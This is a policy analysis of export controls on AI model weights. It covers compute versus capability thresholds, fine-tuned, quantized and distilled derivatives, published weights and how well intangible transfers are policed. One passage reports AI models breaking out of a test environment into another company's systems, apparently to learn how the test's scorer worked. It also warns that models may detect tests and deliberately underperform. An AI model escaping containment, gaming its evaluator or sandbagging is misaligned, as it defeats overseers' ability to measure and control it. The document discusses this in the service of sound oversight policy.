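Some developers have written their own capability thresholds. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The "Critical" level for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. These thresholds describe what governments fear more directly than any count of training operations does. But to classify a model by them, an exporter would have to decide what counts as "meaningful"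 help, and two honest companies might decide differently.

### Can officials trust the scores?

A test result depends partly on how the test was run. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed-weight models to measure the models' full ability, so the scores do not apply to the models that customers use. This is the right choice for an export control on weights, because a recipient could also remove the safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark.

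The choice of measure can change the result just as much. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the leading models on average, but it completed the attack only about a sixth as often as the strongest model. It scored zero on full control of V8. Someone who wanted Kimi K3 above or below the line could choose the measure that put it there.

A high score does not prove that a model could do the same in the real world. The institutes' network was weakly defended, and the NCSC observed that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more computing power. A licensing authority would have to decide how hard testers should try before it accepts that a model cannot do something.

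Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In July 2026, several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. A model that can work out what a test rewards might learn to fail it, particularly if its developer benefits from a low score.

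The same incident shows that testing itself can be dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski blame it on OpenAI's decision to disable the safeguards and on inadequate isolation of the test environment. A law that required developers to test their most capable models without safeguards would also have to require secure test sites.

The last weakness is that developers mostly test their own models. They know the models best, but they also have money at stake. This may now lead some of them to exaggerate what their models can do. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous models are partly driven by pressure to raise capital. If a high score meant losing foreign sales, developers would have an incentive to understate their models' capabilities.

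Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser without help. That kind of ability reportedly prompted the government's order of June 2026, so other companies could learn to disclose less about what their models can do. An export control that relies on companies' own reports therefore needs penalties for hiding results, or independent testers with enough access to produce their own results.

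### Using compute to decide which models to test

Governments could use both measures, with a compute threshold to identify the models that need testing and the test results to determine which of those need a licence. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government before exporting the weights. If the model then scored below the capability level set for licensing, the developer could export the weights without a licence.

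Under this arrangement, the compute threshold's errors do less harm. A harmless model that exceeds the threshold faces a test lasting perhaps a few weeks instead of a presumption of denial, so the government can set the threshold low. If dangerous models currently take 10²⁶ operations to train and the threshold is 10²⁵, a threefold annual improvement in training efficiency would take about 2.1 years to bring an equally dangerous model below the threshold. But a lower threshold means more models to test, and government institutes have limited staff.

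The EU's AI Act already combines several approaches, although it regulates models placed on the European market, not exports. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. Caputo explains that evaluations or a decision of the European Commission can also put a model in this group, and that the Commission must keep the criteria up to date. He expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff and the EU's AI Office lacks the resources to examine every model. If testing under an export control is slow or badly funded, the compute threshold that triggers it could likewise end up deciding which models are controlled.

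President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used compute as a stopgap. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Officials could also designate models by name, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's. This lets them act on the latest evidence, including evidence about a small model that no compute threshold would catch. But a developer can't know in advance whether its model will be listed, and a competitor with a similar model may face no restriction. Designation therefore works better as an emergency measure than as the main rule, and it should have an expiry date, as the temporary American listing procedure does.

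Any numerical threshold would also need regular revision. A delay like the 14 months between Wassenaar's decision of December 2009 and the report to Congress would be far too long for a threshold based on training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3.6 in that time. Governments could avoid some of this delay by writing the decline into the control entry, so that the threshold falls by a set amount each year unless they vote to change it.

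Once anyone can download a model that meets the pass mark in a capability test, refusing to license a similar one achieves little, so governments would have to raise the mark, as they did with the limits on computers. The 2025 US control-list entry allowed for this by excluding closed-weight models less capable than the best published model. To use that exclusion, a developer would have needed some way to compare its model's capability with that of published models, so even a control based on compute needed some measure of capability.

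## Do fine-tuned, distilled and quantized models inherit the control?

A control-list entry for weights describes one file, but an engineer can make a quantized version in hours and a fine-tuned one in days. If every altered version counts as a new item, an exporter can escape the control by altering the file. But keeping every version controlled permanently may extend the control to small models that pose no danger.

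### How existing rules treat copies and changes

Under Wassenaar's General Technology Note, controlled technology stays controlled even when someone uses it for an unlisted product. Software entries often cover "modified" programs too. The American entry 4D001, for example, may cover an ordinary circuit-design program once a company has adapted it to develop certain listed computers.

According to Mondaq, American export controls also apply to foreign goods that contain more than a minimum share of American content, and to some that are the "direct product" of American technology or equipment.

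The minimum share is usually 25% of the product's value, or 10% for a few heavily embargoed countries. Only American content that would itself need a licence for the destination counts. Suppose a German machine sells for €1 million and contains €300,000 of American parts that need a licence for the destination. The share is 30%, so the manufacturer needs American permission to sell the machine there. With €200,000 of such parts, it would need permission only for the embargoed countries.

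The foreign direct product rule covers items based on how they were made, regardless of what they contain. An advanced AI chip made in Taiwan can be subject to American law because the factory uses equipment based on American technology, even if the chip never enters the United States.

The minimum-content rule would be hard to apply to weights. When a Korean company fine-tunes an American model, the two companies' work is mixed in the same numbers, and the original model often has no market price because its developer doesn't sell copies. The direct product rule is easier to apply because there are records of the chips used in a training run.

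### What the American entry said about derivatives

Entry 4E091, which the United States removed in November 2026, is the only control-list text so far that deals with derivatives of AI models. It counted all further training of a model towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A closed-weight model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²⁴ would have reached 1.01 × 10²⁶, so its developer could have exported the original freely but would have needed a licence for the fine-tuned version.

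Training only adds operations, so further work could not bring a model back below the threshold. A closed-weight model could stop being controlled only if someone published a sufficiently capable competing model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security treated models built on published weights more generously. A company could download a model, train it further and keep the result secret without bringing it under control, provided that the extra training stayed within an allowance:

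allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × B

Here B is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The percentage is a share of B, not of the operations used to train the company's own starting model.

| B | 25% of B | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |

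The entry itself gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25%, but the Bureau's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, and Mondaq gives 10²⁵ or 10%.

Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, B is also 9 × 10²⁵, and a company trains that model further in secret. If the company uses 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, but the allowance exempts the new model. If it uses 3 × 10²⁵, it needs a licence. The Bureau described the permitted amount as relatively small, yet 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 8,000 H100 chips for three months and are enough to change a model's abilities a great deal.

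For weights trained abroad, the Bureau adapted a direct product rule written for factories. It treated a data centre as a plant, its chips and servers as "major components" of the plant, and the weights as the plant's product. According to a note, the rule also covered foreign weights changed by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". If a French company trained a model above the threshold on listed chips and a Swiss partner then quantized it on an ordinary office computer, the quantized weights would still have been subject to American law.

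Only the direct product rule mentioned quantization. The entry defined parameters as values "learned during training", so an exporter of American weights could have argued that the rounded values in a quantized copy are not the ones the model learned. The Bureau would very likely have rejected this argument, but a future entry should mention quantized copies explicitly, wherever they come from.

### Smaller and blended copies

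Quantization rounds a model's weights. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. In practice, each small group of weights gets its own scale, which reduces the rounding errors.

A quantized model usually keeps much of the original's ability. In published comparisons, 8-bit copies tend to score almost as well as the originals and good 4-bit copies slightly worse, although the loss varies by task and grows quickly below about 3 bits. Some developers now train models to run at 4 bits from the start. A 4-bit copy of a dangerous model is therefore likely to be dangerous too, as well as easier to steal and cheaper to run.

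Quantization can undermine a control that depends only on test results. If a licence were required for any model that completes a simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts, a developer whose model succeeds 52% of the time could quantize it until the rate fell to 48% and export it without a licence. The recipient might then recover the lost performance by fine-tuning the model a little or letting it make more attempts.

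Pruning raises the same problem. Removing a fifth of a model's weights doesn't change how much compute was used to train it, so if the original is above a compute threshold, the pruned copy is too.

Training compute is harder to count for merged models. Two models that each took 6 × 10²⁵ operations would together exceed 10²⁶, but 4E091 had no rule on whether to add them. Simple averaging works mainly for models that share a base model. If the base model took 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations and each fine-tuning took another 10²⁴, the sensible total is 6.1 × 10²⁵, which counts the shared training once. Merging controlled weights with published ones is more worrying, because even a model with only a half share of the controlled weights may keep some of the controlled model's dangerous skills.

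### Fine-tuning without sending the model

Developers often fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. They train a small extra file, called an adapter, which the recipient adds to the original. In the most common method, known as low-rank adaptation, each large table of weights W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. A square table with 8,192 rows has about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 262,000 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for a model with a trillion weights would take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits.

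An adapter is useless without its base model, so a rule could reasonably exempt most adapters. An adapter becomes dangerous when the recipient already has the base model, because it is public or someone stole it. If an enrichment company trains an adapter for a published model on confidential centrifuge drawings, sending that small file abroad could transfer as much controlled technology as sending the whole fine-tuned model.

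Under 4E091, an adapter for a published model would not normally have needed a licence, since training one rarely takes close to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That was reasonable for an entry about general capability, and the nuclear rules could still have applied to the centrifuge data. An adapter for a covered closed-weight model would probably have needed a licence, because the adapter's values were also learned in training that model.

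Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. A developer might train a version that no longer answers questions about pathogens and ask to export it without a licence. But suppressed knowledge often returns after a little more training, so officials should try to restore it before they test the model.

### A small student with a large teacher

A distilled model (the student) need not share any weights with the model it imitates (the teacher), and it can be far cheaper to train. By the usual formula, a student with 70 billion weights that trains on a trillion tokens uses

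6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²³ operations,

about 1/240 of the American threshold. At the speeds assumed earlier, 758 H100s could finish the run in about 16 days. That is the number at which the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips starts to apply, so a Chinese company could rent enough computing power to train the student without exceeding the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit counts linked data centres together, but a run this small would not need to be split.

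The Bureau had anticipated this problem in a technical note to 4E091. The note applied when more than 10% of a student model's training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the teacher. The developer then had to add the operations that generated the data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train the teacher.

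Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the teacher's answers account for 11% of the student's training, the student's official total rises from 4.2 × 10²³ to just over 2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. At 9%, the teacher's operations aren't counted. This difference of two percentage points changes the total almost 500-fold but would hardly change what the student can do.

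Under the note, when several closed-weight teachers together supplied more than 10%, the developer had to count the one that had used the most training. This appears to have closed one loophole, but another remained because already published data did not count towards the 10%.

The note could also restrict harmless students. The exemption for models weaker than the best published one compared numbers of operations rather than test scores. If B was 1.5 × 10²⁶, a student with an official total of 2 × 10²⁶ did not qualify, even if anyone could download a more capable model. This was probably unintended, because the Bureau's introduction described the exemption in terms of how powerful a model was.

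### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

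The agencies say the companies hid what they were doing by spreading their requests over the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that conceal who the user is. The companies also used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Some campaigns aimed to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than a bare answer.

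The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategies. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents partly supports this. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation has spread from research into industry, that companies are developing software to automate it, and that the government encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But the article adds that distillation is legal and common elsewhere, and that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Wide use of distillation therefore doesn't prove that a laboratory's best model depends on it.

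Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised it in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened covert, large-scale distillers with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

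The technical note in 4E091 would probably have missed much of this activity, even if the Bureau had enforced it, because its test was based on the extracted data's share of training, which is a poor guide to how much a student model learned from its teacher. Ten billion tokens is a great deal of text to extract from a rival, but only 1% of a trillion-token training run. A company can benefit greatly from a small amount of such data by using it late in training to teach a particular skill.

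A laboratory in Beijing that distils an American model already has the student model, so an American licence requirement could at most affect where the laboratory sends the student's weights next. Even then, the requirement would apply only if the laboratory had trained the student on chips covered by the direct product rule.

### Proving where a model came from

Any rule about derivatives needs a way to settle disputes over a model's origin. An examiner with both files can directly compare the weights of a quantized, pruned or fine-tuned copy with those of the original. If two developers train the same architecture separately, the weights in matching positions should be almost unrelated. Chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√*n* across *n* unrelated pairs, or roughly 0.0001 for a table of 67 million weights. The correlation between a lightly fine-tuned or 4-bit copy and its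 original is usually close to 1, which coincidence can't plausibly explain.

Someone can try to disguise a copied model by shuffling the units within a layer, since their order is arbitrary, and making the matching change in the next layer. The shuffled model gives identical answers but fails a position-by-position comparison with the original. An examiner can usually undo this by matching up similar units first. Long retraining disguises a copy better, but it costs more and may damage the model.

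A match can also be misleading, because two companies that fine-tuned the same published model will have very similar weights even if neither has seen the other's work. The examiner has to subtract the published weights and compare what remains.

None of this works for a distilled model. The evidence comes from the student model's behaviour, such as repeating its teacher's unusual mistakes or false details that the teacher's developer planted in its answers. These signs can have an innocent explanation, because the internet now contains a lot of AI-written text and the student's developer may have collected some of it by accident. The teacher's access logs are often better evidence, but they show only that someone collected the answers. Because access can run through resellers and shared accounts, linking those answers to a particular student may require an informant or the student's training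 records.

### Lineage, capability or conduct

Governments could decide whether to control a derivative model based on its ancestry, what it can do, or how its maker obtained the material. The table applies each kind of rule to four cases.

| Derivative | Lineage | Capability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of controlled weights | Controlled | Controlled if it still reaches the mark | Depends on how the holder got the original |
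| Adapter for a controlled model | Controlled if the rule names adapters | Testers need the base model | Depends on how the maker got access |
| Student distilled with permission | Controlled only if the rule counts teachers | Controlled if it reaches the mark | Allowed |
| Student distilled in secret | Controlled only if the rule counts teachers | Controlled if it reaches the mark | Penalties for the distiller |

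Control by lineage suits files computed directly from controlled weights. The exporter knows where the file came from, an examiner can check this, and rounding or pruning the weights does not remove the control. The weakness is that the control never ends, so a frontier model cut down to a tiny version that only translates menus would still need a licence. The burden should therefore be on the developer to show, in tests that allow for fine-tuning by the recipient, that a smaller version no longer has the abilities that justified the control.

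Capability is a better test for distilled models than the teacher's training, which 4E091 counted. A student model that learned to break into networks is dangerous regardless of which teacher it learned from, but 4E091's test treats it the same as a harmless student that learned only to write polite emails from a dangerous teacher.

Rules about conduct address a different gap, because a foreign laboratory that distils a model in secret won't apply for a licence. Sanctions can penalise the laboratory without anyone having to decide whether using a hosted model is an export. But they require convincing evidence against a named company, and they can't recover the student model. Developers can act sooner by checking customers' identities, limiting bulk use and withholding the model's detailed reasoning, though each of these measures also makes the service less useful to honest customers.

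## What can be controlled once weights are published?

The regimes exempt technology and software in the public domain, so governments that follow their rules give up control over a model's weights once the developer lets anyone download and share them. In most fields this exemption does little to weaken controls, because published material, such as a paper on centrifuges, only describes a machine. The exemption matters more for AI models because the published weights are the finished product.

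Someone who downloads published weights still needs hardware to run them, but not a great deal. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026, and Webster and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. Three servers with eight H100 chips each could hold it and leave some memory for the calculations. Smaller published models need much less. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free tools already run quantized copies of them on home computers, where no cloud provider can monitor what users do.

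Under the American entry 4E091, a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but the exemption for published weights would have let it post the same file for the whole world without one.

### Do restrictive licences count?

The regimes' test is whether the item is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Many models that developers call open-weight have licences with conditions, so a lawyer would have to ask whether a condition limits who may receive a copy or only what people may do with it. The table shows how the test would probably apply to some typical licence terms.

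| Condition in the licence | What it limits | In the public domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none, as in the MIT licence of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model | Very little | Yes |
| Large companies must make a deal before selling access to the model | Commercial hosting | Probably |
| No use for weapons or cyberattacks | Use | Probably |
| No copies for people in certain countries | Dissemination | Doubtful |
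| Approved researchers only, who may not share the file | Dissemination | No |

Kimi K3's licence belongs in the second row. Webster and Xu explain that companies and researchers can use the model internally for free, but a company with annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell it as a cloud service. This condition hardly restricts the spread of the weights, because a host that sells access does not pass them on.

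The fourth row creates a bad incentive. A developer that forbids users to pass its model to embargoed countries might lose the exemption and need an export licence, whereas one that imposes no conditions would keep it.

Leaked weights are harder to classify. The developer never agreed to unrestricted sharing, but the person who posted the file imposed no restrictions, and the definition does not specify whose permission counts. A government would probably refuse to treat stolen weights as published, which would help it prosecute people who pass them on but would not recover the weights.

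### The gun-design files

American law already controls published files for 3D-printing guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that opposes gun control, posted files for printing a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and copied them to other sites.

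Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The following year, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. It reasoned that anything the group posted in the meantime would stay online indefinitely, even if the group lost. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but several states sued and got the settlement blocked.

In January 2020 the US government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department ordinarily exempts published technology, which would have left the files uncontrolled, so the department wrote an exception, 15 CFR 734.7(c). Software or technology for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays under control if someone posts it online in a format that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly.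 Published drawings that a person would first have to convert remain exempt.

The states thought this was too weak and persuaded a judge to block the transfer of the files to the Commerce Department. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The exception therefore survived without a ruling on whether it violates freedom of speech, a question the encryption cases also left open. Copies of the original files kept circulating on file-sharing sites throughout the litigation.

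A government could write a similar exception for weights, which ordinary software can load and run just as a 3D printer can use a gun file. The exception would give the government grounds to stop a domestic company from publishing a dangerous model, which could matter a great deal if that company were ahead of everyone else. But it would not remove copies already online or stop foreign companies from publishing their models.

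### How far behind are open models?

Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, according to the National Law Review. This figure probably overstates China's share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to cheaper models.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed-weight models by finding the earlier closed-weight model that each open-weight model roughly matched. The paper describes two kinds of test: 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

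| Open-weight model | Test | Closed-weight model it roughly matched | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models appear to be catching up. It believes its method slightly underestimates open models, because testers did not try to get the best out of each one. But it warns that the results do not show whether open models will match the unusually large advances two closed models made in April 2026.

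The National Law Review reports that the American institute, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. This differs somewhat from the British estimate but does not contradict it, because the British estimate covers only cyber skills.

Kimi K3, released after those tests, narrowed the gap further. In a joint assessment by the two institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further on average on the simulated network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they call the results preliminary.

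K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. A 10% success rate matters more for a model that people can download, because nobody can close an attacker's account after the first failure. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. However, one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 44%. The institutes gave the model initial access to a network deliberately built with a route through it, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-defended network, early failures might alert the defenders.

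### A floor that foreign releases can raise

Entry 4E091 did not cover closed-weight models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If the best published model came from a Chinese company and would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, an American company could export a closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence.

Each sufficiently strong release, from any country, would therefore have narrowed the American control without a vote or a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security would no longer have required licenses to export models whose equivalents anyone could download. But foreign companies could also have partly decided what American law covered. A government that wanted to weaken the control could have paid a company to publish its best model.

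The exclusion would have worked badly for models with uneven skills. The National Law Review reports that K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Yet the joint assessment found it far behind the leading closed models at exploiting software flaws. If officials had judged K3 by its general coding ability, its release might have exempted closed models that are much better at breaking into computers from controls. A future exclusion should compare models on the dangerous skill that justifies the control.

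### Is it still worth controlling closed weights?

Supporters of a control can argue that defenders benefit from the months before an equivalent open model appears. UK AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their own weaknesses. Four months is enough to repair many flaws, and a control would keep the most capable models from attackers while the fewest defences exist.

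But the gap is not evidence that export controls work, because nobody enforced 4E091 and closed-weight developers kept their models secret for commercial reasons. A licence requirement would add protection only where a developer wanted to send its weights to a site where they might be stolen. That protection could still be valuable, since a single theft could end a lead of several months at once.

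Critics argue that restrictions push users towards less supervised alternatives. According to one Just Security essay, export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective, and could disrupt innovation and reduce American influence. Another warns that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would lead governments, universities and start-ups to build on Chinese models. Both are mainly objections to stopping publication, so they have much less force against a rule that covers only unpublished weights.

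Gomes argues that restricting access can displace risk instead of reducing it, and cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The smuggling is good evidence that people evade hardware controls, but it provides little evidence about whether attackers denied one model would do equal harm with another. Gomes also notes that researchers removed safety training from both open and closed models by fine-tuning, in one case with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Restricting publication therefore doesn't solve the problem of fine-tuning, but it lets the developer withdraw access to fine-tuning later, which is impossible once people hold the weights.

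The burden on exporters depends on how quickly the control lapses. A developer may wait months for an export licence, and by the time officials decide, an equally good model may be free to download. Foreign customers may also prefer a weaker model that no government can take away, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries that could lose access to American models. A control on closed weights therefore makes most sense if it covers only the few models that are clearly ahead and automatically stops applying to each one once an equivalent is public.

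### What the United States has chosen

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. It assessed the danger that a published model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. That assessment might be different now, because no open model available then could have completed the attack that K3 completed in 2026.

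The Biden administration nevertheless exempted published weights from 4E091, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for voluntary government testing of models before release. The framework exempts open-weight models from American companies and asks only the makers of closed American models with leading cyber capabilities to take part, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

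Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish their weights. This seems right, because testing before publication is the last chance to keep a dangerous open model from being released, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct mistakes later. The separate exemption for open models matters only if an American one reaches the capability threshold, since the threshold already excludes models that aren't good enough at hacking to need the test. Current American open models may fall below it.

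American officials cannot test Chinese models before release without the developers' cooperation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban could protect American users from hidden flaws or dependence on a Chinese supplier, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading the same weights.

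### What governments can still reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Cloud hosting is one possible chokepoint. Most people do not own enough hardware to run a model as large as K3, so they rent access from a company that does. Moonshot's licence requires almost every such company to sign a contract with it, and Webster and Xu point out that these contracts give the US government something to regulate. A government could forbid the contracts, though it could not easily find someone who runs the model privately.

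Governments can also still control private help with published models. Technology controls may apply to a published model that someone has fine-tuned on confidential data, and advice on adapting a model could count as technical assistance if it conveys unpublished technology for a listed missile.

Governments can also restrict the chips that developers need to train the next model. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case. As one condition, cloud companies receiving the chips had to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to the National Law Review. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of concerns about diversion (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

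K3 may show how hard such controls are to enforce. A White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build it, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the official is right, the government could still penalise Moonshot and its suppliers, but people who have already downloaded K3 would keep a working model.

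## How well have controls on intangible transfers been enforced?

A licence requirement for unpublished weights would depend on developers obeying it, because no customs officer would see the file leave. Governments have had the same problem with emailed drawings and downloaded software for more than two decades. Their enforcement record is hard to judge because none of the three regimes publishes figures on it, and undetected transfers can't be counted.

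### What the record leaves out

Nobody knows what share of violations the authorities detect, so the total can't be reliably estimated from prosecutions and settlements. Twenty known violations could mean a total of 40 if half are detected, or 2,000 if one in a hundred is.

Bromley and Maletta (2018) explain in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* that an electronic or spoken transfer may leave no clear physical trace, so officials struggle to stop it or prove it happened. A licence can oblige a company to keep records, but an inspector can't easily tell whether the records are false. Dutch customs officials had a similar worry about cloud storage, because they could demand strong security but didn't know how to check it. Enforcement relies heavily on companies policing themselves.

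Most of the known cases are American. In *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, Héau and Brockmann (2024) found 22 missile-related cases in public sources, from only four exporting countries. Their annex has 21 entries, 17 of them American. It marks 13 as prosecutions, which here include civil settlements, and 12 of those are American.

This doesn't mean American companies break the rules more often. Héau and Brockmann point out that American law covers more, including deemed exports, and that the US government seems keener to prosecute violations and publicise them. Many other governments, even within the MTCR, have little experience of investigating such transfers. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that it was considering information on 161 potential cases of joint research with North Korean scholars since 2017, but none of the prosecutions in the annex concerns North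 Korea.

Governments also disagree about what counts as a violation. Bromley and Maletta found that Britain considered the location of the person opening a file, and did not treat uploading the file to a foreign server as an export. American officials penalised a company partly because its email system had backed up controlled files in Germany. The disagreement extends to software that customers use on a server without downloading it, according to WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025).

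### How eight cases began

The table shows eight cases chosen to illustrate different kinds of violation.

| Case | Material transferred | How the case began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reece Roth, American professor, 2009 | Data on plasma technology for drones, to a foreign employee | Unclear | Four years in prison |
| Hamid Reza Karimi, professor in Norway, 2015 | Knowledge useful for hypersonic missiles, to Chinese researchers | Unclear | Expulsion |
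| Honeywell, 2021 | Technical drawings, through a file-exchange tool, to China, Mexico and elsewhere | Unclear | $13 million |
| Jonathan Soong, software administrator, 2022–23 | Flight-test software, to a Chinese university | Unclear | 20 months in prison |
| 3D Systems, 2023 | Design files, to China, Germany and Taiwan | A customer's disclosure and an official's visit | Up to $27 million |
| Boeing, 2024 | Data on military aircraft and missiles, to staff and contractors in 19 countries | Its own disclosures | $51 million |
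| RTX, 2024 | Defence data, some of it on a laptop taken to Lebanon | Its own disclosures | $200 million |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools, to a Chinese military university | Unclear, but not its own disclosure | More than $140 million |

Two of the eight cases began with the company's own disclosures. A third began with a customer's disclosure and a federal agent's outreach visit to the company. The accounts used here don't make clear how the other five began, and no account of any of the eight describes an authority detecting a transfer in progress.

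Héau and Brockmann note that governments usually depend on their intelligence services to learn about intangible transfers, and those services rarely explain their methods in public. Some of the cases whose origin is unclear may therefore have begun with intelligence. Self-disclosure may also look more common than it is, because a company without a working compliance department is unlikely to find and report its own violations.

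### Careless companies

3D Systems, an American company that prints parts to order, made controlled spacecraft parts and military electronics. It emailed the design files to its Chinese subsidiary to get price quotes, and gave two foreign employees in the United States access to controlled data. Officials alleged 151 violations. Héau and Brockmann found no sign in the case documents that anyone meant to help a missile programme. The company had labelled its controlled files poorly and had no formal compliance system.

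Boeing's violations included downloads from an internal document library. Three employees in China downloaded data on fighter jets, an attack helicopter and other military equipment 25 times between 2013 and 2017, Isidore reported for CNN. Staff and contractors in 18 other countries made another 80 unauthorised downloads. The State Department based its charges on 24 disclosures that Boeing submitted between December 2017 and September 2022.

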